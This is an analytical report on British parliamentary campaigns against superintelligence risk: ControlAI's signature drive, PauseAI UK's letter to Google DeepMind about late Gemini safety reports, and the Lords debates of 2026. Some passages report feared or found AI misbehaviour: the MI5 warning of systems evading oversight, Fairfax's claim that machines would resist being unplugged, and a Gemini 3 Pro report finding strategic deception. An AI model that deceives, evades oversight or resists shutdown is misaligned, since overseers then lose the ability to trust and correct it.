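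The signatories who spoke to the press wanted different things. Goldsmith called for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence until people know how to contain it. Camrose wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, which developers would have to test and equip with off switches. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, asked for a watchdog over the public sector's use of AI and minimum testing standards for companies, according to *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation*, an article by the Christian charity CARE. He mentioned harm to mental health and the environment as well as the danger that AI might not share human values. All three positions are compatible with the statement, but a minister could satisfy Croft without doing anything about superintelligence.

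The technology department replied that AI was "already regulated in the UK" under existing rules and that its position had not changed. Its spokesperson mentioned neither a bill nor the manifesto promise that the campaign was asking the government to keep. The launch brought publicity but no new commitment. According to García Martínez, it also brought contact with people whom ControlAI had not approached.

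### What the success rate leaves out

ControlAI's most impressive claim is that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), makes this claim in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*. Two members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, give the most detailed version of the figure in an assessment they published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. One of them posts as lgonza.

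They report more than 160 meetings and 125 signatures. Some members signed by email or before their meeting began, so dividing signatures by meetings, which gives 78%, does not give the success rate. Among members who were not already supporters when their meeting started, 48.5% signed.

Even if all 160 meetings had been first briefings of people who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would yield about 78 signatures, and the true number is probably lower because at least some meetings were follow-ups. Around 47 of the 125 signatories, more than a third, must then have signed without ControlAI winning them over in a briefing. Many of them may still have been responding to its emails, or to a colleague it had briefed, but the assessment's remark that the signatures "came from" the meetings is too simple.

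The share of briefed members who signed also rose, from one in three in May 2025 to nearly one in two. If both figures are right, about two-thirds of the members briefed after May must have signed, unless some of those briefed earlier took months to decide. By then García Martínez had improved her pitch, and members could see a long list of colleagues who had already signed. They had also read more news about AI. The average doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the rise.

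The signatures also cannot show how many minds the briefings changed. Miotti says ControlAI began by writing to all UK lawmakers, of whom there are more than 1,500, and those who agreed to a meeting were presumably more curious or more worried than the rest. To measure the effect of a briefing, ControlAI would have to compare members it briefed with similar members it did not. It could, for example, invite a random half of those willing to meet and wait a few months before seeing the others, though a campaign in a hurry is unlikely to do this.

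MPs may have been harder to convince than peers or devolved members. Of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 42% (about 59) were with MPs or their staff, 35% (about 49) with peers and 22% (about 31) with devolved members. The list of signatories has 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 devolved members. The comparison is rough because the dates do not match exactly and some people signed without a meeting, but it is consistent with MPs having more to lose by signing.

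### Measured against other campaigns

To find out whether 125 signatures in sixteen months was a good result, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They chose well-known, fairly successful campaigns that differed in method and size. For each, they estimated how many supporters it recruited, how long that took and how many staff worked on it. They also noted each campaign's initial advantages, such as well-connected founders or a public that already agreed.

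Two of the eight are not much help with the question, because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign was recruiting local councillors and Greenpeace was collecting pledges from voters. The other six asked members of Parliament for something, though not always the same thing.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Average per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators, 93 of them at Westminster | 16 months | 94 | about 3 |
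| People's Pledge (for a referendum on EU membership) | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (for a climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| Zero Hour (for a climate and nature bill) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | about 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | about 50 MPs | about 3 years | 17 | up to 2, informally |
| Conservative Environment Network | more than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
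| Results UK (on international development) | more than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |

The two authors conclude that ControlAI's recruitment was among the fastest they found, and they think that, at 31 signatures per staff member per year, it was also among the most efficient. They add that it had none of the advantages the other campaigns began with. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, when polls showed 61% of the public wanted a referendum. The Big Ask had Thom Yorke of the band Radiohead at its launch, about 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than a hundred organisations. ControlAI was asking about a danger that most parliamentarians had never considered. The authors could find only one serving legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before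 ControlAI's campaign began.

The comparison changes if only MPs are counted. Their support is the hardest to get, and they decide whether a bill passes the Commons. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after sixteen months and Zero Hour had 192 after five and a half years, which is about 35 a year for each. The People's Pledge was more than twice as fast. The 32 devolved members make up a quarter of ControlAI's total but have no vote on a UK bill. Zero Hour could also claim to be just as efficient overall, since its one or two staff gained 45 supporters a year, or between 22 and 45 each. However, ControlAI counts only its own staff, while Zero Hour also had more than 75,000 registered supporters to write to MPs. Zero Hour may also have gained support faster at the start than its five-year average suggests.

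ControlAI's rate depends on the start date used. The comparison begins in December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September and the systematic ones to November. Counting from September lowers the average to 75 a year, which is still fast. The low averages for Results UK and the Conservative Environment Network do not show that they were slow, because both have spent decades maintaining their membership rather than trying to reach a total quickly.

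The paper also rates how much each campaign asked of its supporters, and it gives ControlAI's request a "high" rating. This seems generous, because Zero Hour received the same rating for asking members to back a specific bill, whereas a Labour MP can sign ControlAI's statement by agreeing with the party's manifesto. The word "extinction" does make the statement more awkward to sign than an early day motion on climate change.

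The data on ControlAI came from its impact report, its website and conversations with its staff. Some of those staff founded Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. To its credit, the paper discloses all this and asks for criticism. It concludes that giving ControlAI more money is likely to be among the most cost-effective things a person worried about extinction can do. The evidence does not support a conclusion that strong, because it measures signatures per year, and the paper acknowledges that signatures are not policy. The Big Ask got a climate bill into the Queen's Speech eighteen months after its launch. At about the same age, ControlAI could point to two debates in the Lords and an amendment that the Commons had not yet considered.

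The paper makes a fair point that ControlAI's opponents in the industry had far more access to ministers. From official disclosures, it counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, companies outnumbered everybody else by almost nine to one. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and the paper warns against comparing these meetings directly with ControlAI's briefings of backbenchers. But a small organisation that could not get into ministers' offices had good reason to start with members who were easier to reach.

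### Letters from the public, polls and money

ControlAI says on its website that lawmakers support the campaign partly because of the thousands of messages they have received from the public. Its 2025 report lists more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people, but these went to lawmakers in both the United States and the UK. British subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026, according to lgonza and a co-author, who estimate that these alone produced between five and ten signatures. That is more than 1,000 emails per signature, though each email costs ControlAI almost nothing. The emails may have mattered more indirectly, by making MPs more willing to accept a briefing. García Martínez thinks they did, and that they helped the campaign to spread once it had 40 or 50 supporters.

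She also took opinion polls to her meetings. ControlAI worked with the polling company YouGov on a survey in which 79% of the British public supported creating a UK regulator for AI, and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. Different wording would probably still have produced majorities. But most people will agree that a company should prove its product is safe, because they give up nothing by agreeing. An MP who wants to know whether the subject will affect votes needs to know how voters rank it against the health service or the cost of living, which these two questions didn't measure. Both questions were also about regulation in general, which is relevant to the statement but doesn't show what the public thinks about extinction or a ban.

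ControlAI had between nine and fifteen full-time staff over the period. City AM names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among its backers. Tallinn had long funded work on extinction risk. He founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, and he is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supported the parliamentary group for future generations. This gives some support to critics who complained in 2023 that a few rich technologists were paying for Westminster's interest in extinction. ControlAI could afford to brief 150 parliamentarians because of his money, but most of those who signed had no connection with him and nothing to gain from his approval.

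### Whether signatures are cheap

A sceptic could say that the campaign produced only a list of people who had sent an email. Many signatories knew little about AI before a campaigner explained it to them, and a politician may not have formed a considered judgement after hearing one side for 45 minutes. Many had no career left to risk, and the Labour MPs were only endorsing their own manifesto.

Signing still carried some reputational risk. The staffers who predicted that nobody would sign knew how politicians think about their reputations, so their prediction is evidence that the word "extinction" looked risky in late 2024. Early signatories could not point to many others who had already signed. García Martínez treats a public stance as a better sign of interest than anything members tell her in meetings, because parliamentarians are polite and will not say that she has wasted their time.

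A better reply is to look at what signatories did next. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, Lord Browne argued for a prohibition, calling it something "on which all governments should be able to agree" (Browne, 2026). In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published in February 2026, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, asked Britain to lead an international pause. Alex Sobel used his signature as a starting point for an amendment and then a bill. These positions go well beyond the statement, and each member took his position under his own name and had to defend it.

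They may have been the most committed from the start, rather than becoming so by signing, but signing let ControlAI find them. By May 2026, lgonza and the co-author had credited the briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence, compared with 125 signatures, so most supporters had probably not yet done much more than add their names. Stan reported that more than 70 MPs and peers backed the stronger request for a ban, which was what ControlAI actually wanted, in September. The gap between signing the mild text and asking for a ban was smaller than a sceptic would have guessed, although those members had again only given a signature.

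## PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK, a much smaller group than ControlAI, asked politicians to press a company, whereas ControlAI asked them to press their own government. On 29 August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Sir Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which British politicians accused Google of breaking a safety promise. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their own MPs to ask for signatures. The complaint, about a late and thin safety report, was much narrower than PauseAI's goal of a worldwide pause. Google replied the same day.

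### The promise made at Seoul

The UK and South Korea co-hosted a second AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, six months after the first at Bletchley Park. On its opening day, 16 companies, including Google, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is dated 21 May, though some press reports on the letter date the summit to February 2024.

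The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary, and their wording leaves companies a lot of room. Under paragraph I, companies commit to assessing the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to considering the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under paragraph VII, they commit to being open with the public about how they do this, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. Under paragraph VIII, they commit to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. None of these paragraphs sets a deadline for publication.

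### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat rival models by "meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety tests. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, said the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model and would publish a model card (the document in which a developer normally reports its safety tests) once the model was ready for full production. But TIME pointed out that days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

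The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed results, which concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. Fortune reporters had asked in early April whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) was involved, and Google had not answered, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

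Google did not answer until August, when TIME asked about the letter. It said that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the government's AISI, and that AISI had received the model only after 25 March. By then, Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available to the public.

### How strong the charge is

PauseAI claims that Google explicitly violated paragraph VIII by not saying whether governments were involved in testing, and violated the spirit of paragraph I by publishing late and omitting outside testing from its first report.

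The charge under paragraph VIII is fairly strong. For more than four months, Google would not tell a reporter whether a government had tested its model, so it had hardly explained how governments are involved. Google could say that the paragraph asks for a general explanation of its process, not a list of testers with every model. But it can't easily claim that the information was too sensitive to release, because it then gave it to TIME.

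The charge under paragraph I is weaker. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and the text lets each company judge when outside evaluation is appropriate. It mentions evaluations by a company's "home government", defined as the government of the country where the company is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. The expectation that AISI would see new models early came from Bletchley, where four developers had agreed to testing before release. By April 2024 three of the four had reportedly not provided pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. AISI's late access is the most worrying fact about the release, but it is not clearly a breach of the commitments the letter cites. The letter could not have relied on it, since Google had not yet disclosed it.

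PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) also exaggerates slightly in saying that the model card came "a month later", when it took about three weeks. Its argument about the word "experimental" is more convincing. The commitments don't define deployment, but a company that lets anyone on the internet use a model has deployed it in any sense that matters for safety.

### What the signatories asked for

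The letter asks Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all its future models, and to state for each release which government agencies and independent groups tested it and when. PauseAI had made the same three demands, almost word for word, at a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June, where it was open about its ultimate goal of a moratorium on frontier AI. The letter does not mention a moratorium, but it says that leading researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more.

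Lord Browne warned that if companies like Google treat such commitments as optional, "we risk a dangerous race to deploy increasingly powerful AI". Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights, said that voluntary promises "only work if they're transparent", and that people need to know who tested a model and when. The Bishop of Oxford told TIME to imagine a car maker that asked the public for feedback when the brakes failed. None of the six statements PauseAI UK published with the letter mentions extinction. A politician could sign simply because a large company had broken a promise, and Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, gave more or less that reason.

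The letter had 60 signatories on the day of release, according to press reports, and the campaign's page lists 63. The 63 are 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords (two of them bishops), and 27 members of the devolved legislatures (ten from Scotland, ten from Northern Ireland and seven from Wales). Devolved members make up 43% of this list, compared with about a quarter of ControlAI's.

These figures cast doubt on how much the constituents' emails achieved. The volunteers were writing to MPs, but fewer than a quarter of the signatories were MPs. Volunteers may also have written to their devolved representatives, but members of the Lords have no constituents, and the organisers presumably approached them directly. The emails can therefore account for at most 14 of the signatures from Westminster. Eight of those 14 came from the four Green and four Plaid Cymru MPs, all of whom are also on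 ControlAI's list. Only three came from Labour MPs, even though criticising Google should be easier for them than criticising their own Prime Minister. One email may be enough to persuade an MP from a small party that already takes an interest in AI, but an email from a constituent evidently wasn't enough for most other MPs.

### Google's reply and the choice of target

A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". This was true but did not address the complaint, which was about when the checks happened and what Google had told the public about them.

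Other companies had disclosed as little or less. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had still not published a safety report for it by the time of the letter. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took with its first model card. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, adds that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

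Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK replied that the group was worried about these cases too, and had chosen Google because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. That is a reasonable basis for a British campaign. British politicians have more standing with a London employer than with xAI, and a company that cares about its reputation for safety has more reason to respond. But because the group chose Google for its location, the letter is poor evidence about which company behaved worst. There is also a risk that companies will conclude they would attract less criticism if they promised less.

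Miller told TIME that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and that it was time for real regulation. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records two replies that the technology minister Feryal Clark gave before the letter appeared. On 2 July, she responded to a request that the government discuss the commitments with Google. She said she expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed a safety framework that Google had recently published. Five days later, she gave the same answer to a question about the government's assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro, without providing an assessment.

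### Whether Google changed its practice

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, as a "preview" in November 2025, but this time it published the safety results with the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside testing in some detail, including about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and a finding that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. A company that only wanted to appear compliant might have omitted that finding.

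The report attributes this work to unspecified "third party evaluator(s)". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Google had done better than with Gemini 2.5 but could not understand why it did not name the testers. But according to TechRound, Google credited Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, along with AISI, at the launch. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named the three companies again in December, when Google DeepMind announced a new research agreement with AISI.

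*One year of PauseAI UK* says that AISI also received Gemini 3 Pro before its release, but this is harder to check. In January 2026 a parliamentarian assumed it was true and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had also provided early access. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Because the government will not say, the public has to rely on the companies to report whether they are keeping their promises to the government.

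Google therefore did much of what the letter asked with its next major model. But publishing one report on time does not commit the company to a timetable, and the announcement that named the testers did not give the dates of their tests.

PauseAI UK hints that the letter led to the change, and the timing fits, since the new model came out less than three months later. But there are other plausible explanations. Journalists had been criticising Google since April. The company said it had worked with AISI on testing since 2023, so the late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been a lapse that it would have corrected anyway. It published a new version of its safety framework in September, which it had probably begun drafting before the letter. European Union rules for developers of general-purpose models, which are law, unlike the Seoul commitments, had also started to apply on 2 August. The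 letter is more clearly responsible for a smaller result. Google told TIME who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when AISI received it, because a journalist was writing about the letter.

If the letter did change Google's behaviour, Miller's case for replacing voluntary commitments is slightly weaker, because public embarrassment could enforce them. But enforcement would then depend on a small campaign group noticing each breach and finding a journalist who wants the story.

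### Marches and a petition

PauseAI UK's protests have grown quickly. The first, in King's Cross in 2023, had two people, and the group expected more than 100 outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, according to Foot, in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*. In February 2026, protesters marched through King's Cross past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta and demanded that company heads publicly support a pause, according to PauseAI (2026). Hassabis had already said he would support one in principle. The Wall Street Journal and others covered the march, but no company is known to have changed anything in response.

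*One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance doubles roughly every seven months and describes an imagined future march of a million people. At that rate, attendance would take almost seven years to grow from 300 to a million, reaching it at the end of 2032, well after ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive. PauseAI UK does not expect steady growth to be enough, and thinks a serious but survivable AI disaster would make attendance grow much faster.

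Some protesters have gone further. In 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. He explained in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind* that he was calling on the company's managers and staff to do everything they could to stop the race to more powerful AI. A month after its letter drew attention to the company, PauseAI UK was using a quieter method, and in October it held a screening in Parliament of Trazzi's documentary about a failed Californian AI bill.

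A public petition to Parliament has done much worse. In *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, Woolley asked the government to negotiate an international ban. A petition needs 10,000 signatures to get a government response and 100,000 for Parliament to consider a debate. In mid-2026 this one had 63, less than 1% of the number needed for a response. The letter to Hassabis also had 63 signatures, but they came from politicians, and that was enough to get a story in TIME and a reply from one of the world's largest companies. The petition's failure is weak evidence about public opinion, since most people had probably never heard of it, but it shows how little a petition can do without an organisation to promote it.

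PauseAI UK wants 20 volunteers in every constituency to email their MP and go to meetings together, which would take 13,000 people across the country. For now it relies on a few sympathetic members. One of them, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed, opened the Westminster Hall debate on AI safety that the group had proposed for 10 December 2025, and thanked Miller. Mohamed told MPs that AISI depends on companies' goodwill, and asked for an AI bill. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru called for a global ban on superintelligence until people can understand and control it. No other MPs among the 14 who signed the letter made speeches, and most of the other speakers were more concerned with chatbots, deepfakes, jobs and copyright.

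Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister who had not signed the letter, also raised its complaint. She said she did not completely agree with the government that AI companies were conforming with international agreements (Parallel Parliament, 2025). She asked whether an AI bill would make companies evaluate frontier models before releasing them.

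## The reasons members gave in the Lords debates of early 2026

Four weeks after the Westminster Hall debate, the House of Lords took up the subject, and peers kept to superintelligence more closely than MPs had. Between 8 January and 3 February 2026 they held two short debates on it and questioned ministers about it twice. Speakers in a debate have to give reasons, unlike members who only add their signatures. Most of these speakers thought the danger was serious, but they were much less sure that a treaty could stop it. When Lord Hunt asked for an international moratorium on 29 January, the ten peers who spoke before the minister, including Hunt, split five to five.

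### The MI5 warning

Many speakers referred to a speech by Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. In his annual account of threats to the country, on 16 October 2025, he said that terrorists were using AI for propaganda and to scout targets, and that hostile states were using it to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He said MI5 also had to consider future risks from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

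He put this cautiously in a passage that the House of Lords Library quotes at length in its briefing for the January debate. He mentioned the risk of "hype and scaremongering", described himself as on the whole a tech optimist, and said he was not forecasting the plot of a Hollywood film. But he said AI might cause harm unintentionally, and he thought it would be "reckless to ignore" this. He did not mention superintelligence or extinction in the passage.

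The warning was still very useful to campaigners because MI5 does not sell AI products. A member who felt awkward quoting a technology executive could quote the head of the security service instead. The government did not dispute his warning. On 5 November the Home Office minister Lord Hanson said in reply to a written question that misuse or loss of control of AI "poses serious risks", as Parallel Parliament records.

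### Lord Fairfax asks for a ban

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, obtained a question for short debate on 8 January. He asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" in view of McCallum's warning. According to Hansard, the official record (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2026), he said in his speech that superintelligence was the most pressing issue facing humanity and that companies might build it by 2030. He also said that the machines would not let people pull out the plug.

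Fairfax wanted the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in the UK, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He feared there might be only five years to act. Baroness Cass, a retired paediatrician, agreed with almost everything he said but thought there might be less than five years.

Of the eleven other peers who spoke before the minister, only Lord Goldsmith joined Fairfax in explicitly calling for a prohibition. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted binding legislation in place before superintelligence arrived. Viscount Camrose, the former Conservative AI minister, wanted countries to agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches humans at most tasks. Lord Colgrain, another Conservative, complained that Labour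 had promised regulation and then stalled, leaving businesses unsure what to prepare for. He wanted clarity mainly for the sake of growth.

Some speakers worried about a different kind of loss of control. The Library's briefing distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss, in which people stop overseeing them properly because the systems are too fast, too opaque or too widely trusted. Fairfax was talking about the active kind, while Baroness Kidron's concern was closer to the passive kind. She pointed to a £240 million defence contract that had just gone to the American company Palantir, and argued that Britain was coming to depend on foreign systems it could neither inspect nor leave. She said AI would escape control because people had designed systems "in which no one is responsible".

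Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted the premise of the debate, saying that a growing number of experts thought large language models would never reach human-level intelligence without at least a physical body. She preferred to talk about a power cut in Berlin that had left 45,000 households without electricity, and about the temptation to treat a computer's judgement as infallible. The Library lists excessive trust in automated decisions as one route to passive loss of control, so she had reason to worry about control despite her doubts about superintelligence.

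Lord Leong, a government whip, replied that McCallum had been talking about responsibility, not panic or science fiction. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and was running a project that would distribute up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced systems controllable. He acknowledged that some experts expected AGI by 2030. He neither accepted nor rejected any of Fairfax's three demands.

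Leong said that most AI should come under the existing regulators of whichever sector uses it. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave a free pass to the developers of general-purpose AI. Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate, and added that he personally thought it would be very difficult to write one bill that covered everything. But Labour had promised binding rules for only a handful of companies, and the difficulty of regulating all AI is a weak reason for failing to regulate those few.

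### Lord Hunt asks for a moratorium

Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who had served as a minister under Tony Blair, Gordon Brown and Keir Starmer, raised superintelligence at oral questions on 26 January. The technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, told him that people were still debating how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief, which republishes Hansard. In his own short debate three days later, he asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium.

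Parallel Parliament (2026) has the full exchange. Hunt began by insisting he was no Luddite, and congratulated the government on a scheme, partly paid for by Meta, to bring AI experts into Whitehall. He then made the usual argument that companies were racing one another, and extended it to the military powers, which he said also had a motive to build superintelligence but might lose control of their own weapons and infrastructure. No country had an interest in that, so he thought there was a basis for agreement even in bad times.

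Four speakers supported him. Lord Strasburger thought a moratorium and binding international rules were "our only hope". Baroness Foster, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, wanted ministers to acknowledge extinction risk as a national security priority and lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence. Clement-Jones argued that regulating how people use AI could not work for a system more intelligent than its regulator. The Bishop of Hereford called a moratorium "the only safe way forward".

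The other five were doubtful. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under President Trump and would probably obstruct others. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer at Oxford, had talked to people at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. Lord Patel also thought moratoriums do not work and preferred regulation developed with other countries. Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that Britain would restrict itself while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on.

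Lord Stevenson, from Hunt's own party, objected on principle. He asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, because inquiry and discovery are "deeply ingrained in the human psyche". He was also the most worried about administration. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had not yet met many people's expectations under the Online Safety Act, and he could not see how it would cope with superintelligence as well.

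None of the five dismissed the danger. Neville-Jones spoke of a possible "catastrophe for humanity" and wanted companies to report what they were doing with AI and submit to audits. Tarassenko asked the government to consult on giving AISI a legal basis and requiring companies to open their models for testing. These proposals would be more useful than the moratorium to a minister looking for a compromise, and it would be hard to accuse the people who made them of wanting to stop AI.

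Lloyd replied without mentioning the moratorium. She described AISI's work, guidance from existing regulators and Britain's part in international bodies. She said the government was prepared to take further action but that she could not speculate about legislation. She ended by arguing that Britain should aim to be a global leader in developing and using AI, saying "This is the way that will keep us safest of all." *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reported this as the government's way of dismissing Hunt's proposal.

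Lloyd's argument works better against Kidron's worry than against Hunt's. A country with its own AI companies and data centres depends less on foreign ones and has more say in how its companies build their models. But if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a British one would be no safer than an American one.

### Baroness Berger asks for a date

An oral question may not contain argument, so on 3 February Baroness Berger asked only for the government's assessment of when superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect the UK. Leong replied that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, which would significantly affect the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

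In her follow-up, Berger thanked Leong for indicating that superintelligence was "expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years", which was more than he had said. She argued that Britain regulates medical research and weapons manufacturing and should likewise require independent testing of AI before and after release. She said companies had repeatedly broken their safety pledges and asked when the government would regulate. Leong gave no date, but said it would legislate "where necessary" and carefully, so as not to stifle innovation.

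Only Lord Ranger, a Conservative who co-founded an association of small AI businesses, dissented directly. He said that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and that British firms needed help now to win government contracts. Neither he nor Leong named the experts he was relying on.

Tarassenko kept to the subject, citing the second International AI Safety Report, due out that day, which had found that AI capabilities were improving faster than its experts had anticipated. He proposed a working group on progress towards superintelligence, but Leong instead described AISI's tests, saying it had carried out more than 30 in the last couple of months. He may well have been misquoting a figure he gave peers in January, when he said AISI had tested more than 30 models in total. The remaining questions covered jobs, a human rights treaty, Elon Musk's forecasts and a Californian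 law that requires developers to report on catastrophic risks before releasing a model. When Viscount Colville asked whether Britain might introduce a similar requirement, Leong described the government's plans for investment and training.

Berger's question gave members a date they could quote later, but the government had not endorsed that date and made no commitment. An oral question could not be expected to achieve much more.

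### Why they were worried

Members' most common reason was that the people building the technology were afraid of it. Half of the twelve peers who spoke before Leong on 8 January quoted scientists or AI executives on the danger. Goldsmith said nobody could dismiss these people as Luddites, since they were the architects of the new technology. Cass said, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". Lord Browne, who did not speak in either debate, argued in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that political leaders have a duty to listen when scientists say their own technology threatens humanity's existence.

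Members who wanted a British and official source used MI5's warning in a similar way. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, mentioned fears expressed "by the head of MI5 no less". Speakers tended to make the warning stronger as they repeated it. Fairfax's written question included the words "potential future risks", but he left out "potential future" when he quoted McCallum in his speech. Foster applied McCallum's phrase about recklessness specifically to superintelligent AI. In his February article, Hunt called autonomous AI one of the MI5 director general's "key concerns", whereas McCallum had introduced it as something to explore while his officers dealt with today's threats.

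Members cited nuclear weapons both to convey the scale of the danger and to show that governments could act on it. In December, Browne called superintelligence potentially "the most perilous technological development" since humanity gained the ability to wage nuclear war, according to CARE. In his RUSI article, he explains why he considers it worse than nuclear weapons. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely. He says that today's AI scientists cannot offer the same reassurance, and that a bomb, unlike a superintelligence, is only a tool that somebody has to use. Hunt was more hopeful, pointing out that even Cold War enemies had agreed on disarmament.

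Hardly anyone appealed to future generations, although that argument first got the subject a hearing in Parliament in 2017. Baroness Browning, a Conservative, came closest, saying that as an older person she was concerned for future generations in her family, the country and the world. She asked only for the government's timetable, not for a ban. Outside the Lords, Sobel (2025) made the duty to present and future citizens the main theme of *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, an article for LabourList, a news site about the Labour Party. He combined it with the manifesto promise, which gave Labour readers a more immediate obligation.

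Browning also spoke for members who felt that Parliament had already been fooled once. She said the web had brought opportunities but also harms that legislators "learned far too late to deal with", and that the Lords was still debating those harms almost every week. Foster made the same comparison with social media. Before Christmas, she had asked ministers about talking AI teddy bears, which no regulator oversaw. Members could hold this view without accepting any forecast about superintelligence, because it rests on what happened when technology companies asked for patience before.

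Several speakers thought Britain had a special opportunity. Foster mentioned its power to bring countries together after the Bletchley summit, and Camrose called British leadership an "unrealised opportunity". In print, Hunt added that Britain had helped to negotiate treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons, landmines and the arms trade. Harding gave the example of the philosopher Mary Warnock, whom the government asked in 1982 to examine human fertilisation and embryology. Her committee proposed a ban on experiments on embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when scientists could keep one alive for only two days, and the rule has lasted 40 years. Harding wanted a similar commission for advanced AI, because AISI studies what models do but not what people should let them do.

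The Bishop of Hereford gave a reason outside these groups. Church Times' *Peers debate merits and dangers of super AI* (2026) reports that he quoted a remark that the greatest minds are capable of the greatest vices as well as the greatest virtues. He credited it to Thomas Aquinas, but it comes from René Descartes. He argued that good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and that it is hard to see how an algorithm could contain them. He supported a moratorium until developers could build such virtues into machines and shut the machines down safely.

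### Does expert warning justify a moratorium?

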